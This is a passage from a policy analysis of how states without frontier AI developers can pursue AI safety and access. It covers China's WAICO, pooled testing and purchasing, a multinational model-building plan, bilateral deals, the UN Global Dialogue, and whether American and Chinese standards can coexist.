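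Critics are more concerned about China's influence. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, notes that WAICO is outside the UN system and reflects Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether an open structure will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to members adopting Chinese-led standards.

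This could happen without formal pressure, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. An organisation that trains officials, sets technical standards and coordinates research gradually influences what governments regard as best practice. Members could then promote the Chinese approach in more influential forums, so WAICO could matter without replacing them.

That argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about what WAICO might do, and the organization has done very little yet. The same argument applies to Western bodies that train foreign officials. The Ukrainian intelligence service, which describes WAICO as an alternative to Western standards, has its own reasons to be suspicious of it, since Russia is a founding member.

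Joining WAICO so far seems to require little money and few obligations. The bigger drawback may be the American reaction. A government that hopes to buy advanced American chips should ask the US government before joining whether membership would count against it. It should also check each WAICO standard against its own needs before adopting it, and keep a record of the changes it requested. If China's drafts pass unchanged year after year, the other members have little influence.

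### Pooling tests and purchases

States with considerable economic or diplomatic influence, but less than the great powers, are often called middle powers. In 2026, Britain's technology secretary used the term for the countries Britain wants to work with on AI security. Britain is unusual because it is home to both part of a frontier AI developer and an experienced testing institute. Countries with neither have more to gain from cooperation, although they can contribute less to it.

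Testing is probably the easiest thing to share. The small institute in the hospital example would cost about €1.03 million a year. Five countries that split this equally would pay about €206,000 each, and they could share test questions if they had a language in common. They would have to agree on which models to test first, and a health ministry might have different priorities from a central bank.

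States outside a coalition could also buy AI models jointly. A developer may see no reason to test a model in a language used by one small country's hospitals, but five health ministries with a joint contract could require such a test as a condition of purchase. The developer might offer one ministry a discount to sign alone. The partners could reduce this risk by agreeing on the safety conditions in advance and leaving each country free to negotiate the price.

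Shared testing can produce results within a year. Partners that have spent that year negotiating the office's location without testing any models would do better to commission tests from an existing institute.

### The Oxford plan for multinational development

The most ambitious form of pooling is for several countries to build an advanced model together, as Abecassis and colleagues propose in their Oxford memo. The sponsors would have a model that neither the United States nor China could easily withdraw, and a stronger position in negotiations over safety rules.

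In the memo's sample, the six G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the American figure and a third of China's. If their capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the global rate, they would need a little over two years to reach the American level of May 2025, and American capacity would also have grown by then.

But a single training run doesn't need a whole country's chips. Suppose the six countries could put all 79,000 to work on one model for 90 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. The total would be

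79,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

That is above the threshold in California's law, so the partners could plausibly have trained one very large model, though perhaps not one as good as the best.

The practical difficulties are larger than this calculation suggests. The chips are in different countries, belong mostly to companies that already use them, and would work much less efficiently if linked over long distances. The partners would have to build or rent a large site and choose a host country. They would also need leading researchers, who can earn more elsewhere, and enough money to train a successor once the first model fell behind.

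A multinational project could also make some risks worse. Some dangers, such as model theft, depend on the least careful developer, so every additional frontier developer is another place where security can fail. The sponsors could adopt strict rules from the start, including outside testing and a right for any sponsor to stop a release. But a dozen vetoes may slow the project, and governments that have spent billions would be under pressure to release the model.

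Most developing countries couldn't afford a share, so they would be left out of the new coalition too. To avoid repeating the problem, the founders could give non-members access on published conditions. A useful early test of the plan is whether governments sign contracts for a site and chips. If they only issue joint statements for several more years, they would remain as dependent as before.

### Bargaining with one government or developer

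Bilateral bargaining is usually the fastest course, because it needs the consent of only one other government or company. A state without frontier developers may still have something to offer:

- land and electricity for data centres,
- minerals that chipmakers need,
- speakers of languages that developers can't test well, or
- records from systems that an AI agent has damaged.

The main weakness is that the other side can withdraw access. In June 2026, the EU lost the access to Mythos it had just been offered. A contract with a developer can't prevent this, because the developer has to obey its own government.

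A buyer can still ask the developer and the exporting government for useful terms. The developer could promise to share test results, give notice of changes and help move hospital records to another system if service stops. The exporting government could state its grounds for withdrawing access and agree to give hospitals and other essential services a short transition period. The government's promise might not be binding, but the government would at least have to explain breaking it.

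An open-weight model running on local computers is a sensible backup because nobody abroad can switch it off. The hospital would then have to maintain the safeguards itself and find somebody to test them.

States that bargain separately also compete with each other. Suppose a developer will build one data centre in one of three countries, and the winner would gain €100 million before paying any subsidy. If each country keeps raising its subsidy to beat the other two, the winner may pay almost €100 million and gain very little. If all three agree never to offer more than €20 million, the winner keeps at least €80 million. Governments may also drop safety conditions to beat a neighbour's offer. A limited agreement among the bidders would therefore leave each of them better off, if they all kept to it.

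A state can recognise a bad bargain by comparing successive renewals. If it concedes more each time and the notice period stays at zero, it is becoming more dependent without becoming more secure.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The General Assembly is the only one of these settings where nearly every state has a vote. Its resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, set the terms for two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026.

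At that session, governments without frontier developers could raise their concerns with governments that have such developers. The scientific panel's figures on computing capacity are also useful to a small foreign ministry that can't do such research itself.

The Dialogue couldn't set a binding safety standard, inspect a developer or require anyone to report an incident. Even the General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. States without frontier developers could win almost any vote in the Assembly, but the United States and China could ignore the result.

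Winning UN votes could do some harm if the frontier AI states ignore the results. A strict UN text with no means of enforcement would be what Drezner calls a sham standard. Governments might cite it as proof of progress and do nothing else.

More limited requests have a better chance. Outsiders could ask the next session, in New York in May 2027, to support

- a common definition of a serious AI incident,
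- a public list of national contact offices, and
- published conditions for joining any group that writes safety standards.

None of these requires the United States or China to accept inspections. The first two would help even rivals, and the third would make it easier to see which coalitions are really open.

The May session is also the last under the current mandate, so a government that values the forum should start building support for renewal now. If the mandate lapses, or the session ends without agreement on even a definition, regional groups are probably a better use of diplomats' time. But participation takes few resources, and a state can keep attending while it pursues the other options.

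### Incompatible standards or a common minimum

A government outside the main groups has to consider whether it will eventually be forced to choose between American and Chinese standards. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes China's open-source, development-oriented approach and American export controls as two diverging paths. That is close to China's own framing, and it compares two different things, because a restriction on selling chips isn't a rival method for testing models.

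Two safety standards are incompatible only if a developer can't obey both. Many standards differ without being incompatible. If one group requires a company to report a cyber breach within five days and another allows fifteen, reporting within five days satisfies both. If two groups require different tests, the developer can run both sets, which costs more but may find more faults.

Other rules conflict. One government might require a developer to give its inspectors a model's weights while the developer's home government forbids exporting them. Two governments might make opposite demands about political content. Each group might refuse to accept certificates from laboratories in the other, so a small country's companies would have to pay for certification twice or sell to only one group.

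Evidence for serious incompatibility comes mainly from other fields, such as genetically modified food, and from how governments have grouped themselves. WAICO doesn't include the United States, and the institutes' network doesn't include China. Officials who train in separate systems may find it hard to trust each other's results.

Some evidence also points to a common minimum. In Seoul in 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the same voluntary commitments as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The American and Chinese national standards bodies both take part in the international committee on AI standards. Testing could also be a topic for the US-China dialogue. The two governments haven't agreed on a test, but neither has publicly rejected the idea that developers should test models for severe dangers.

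There is too little evidence so far to show which tendency is stronger, since WAICO has no known safety standards that could conflict with anyone else's. The most likely outcome may be similar rules on reporting incidents and securing models against theft, but lasting conflict over content, access to weights and whose certificates are accepted.

A small state can prepare for that mixture by passing a law that requires evidence of a specific result, such as a hospital model's reliability in the national language, and accepts tests from any laboratory that meets published conditions. It could then use American, Chinese or local evidence. The clearest sign that this is no longer possible would be a trade agreement or aid contract that requires the state to reject the other side's certificates, however good the underlying tests.
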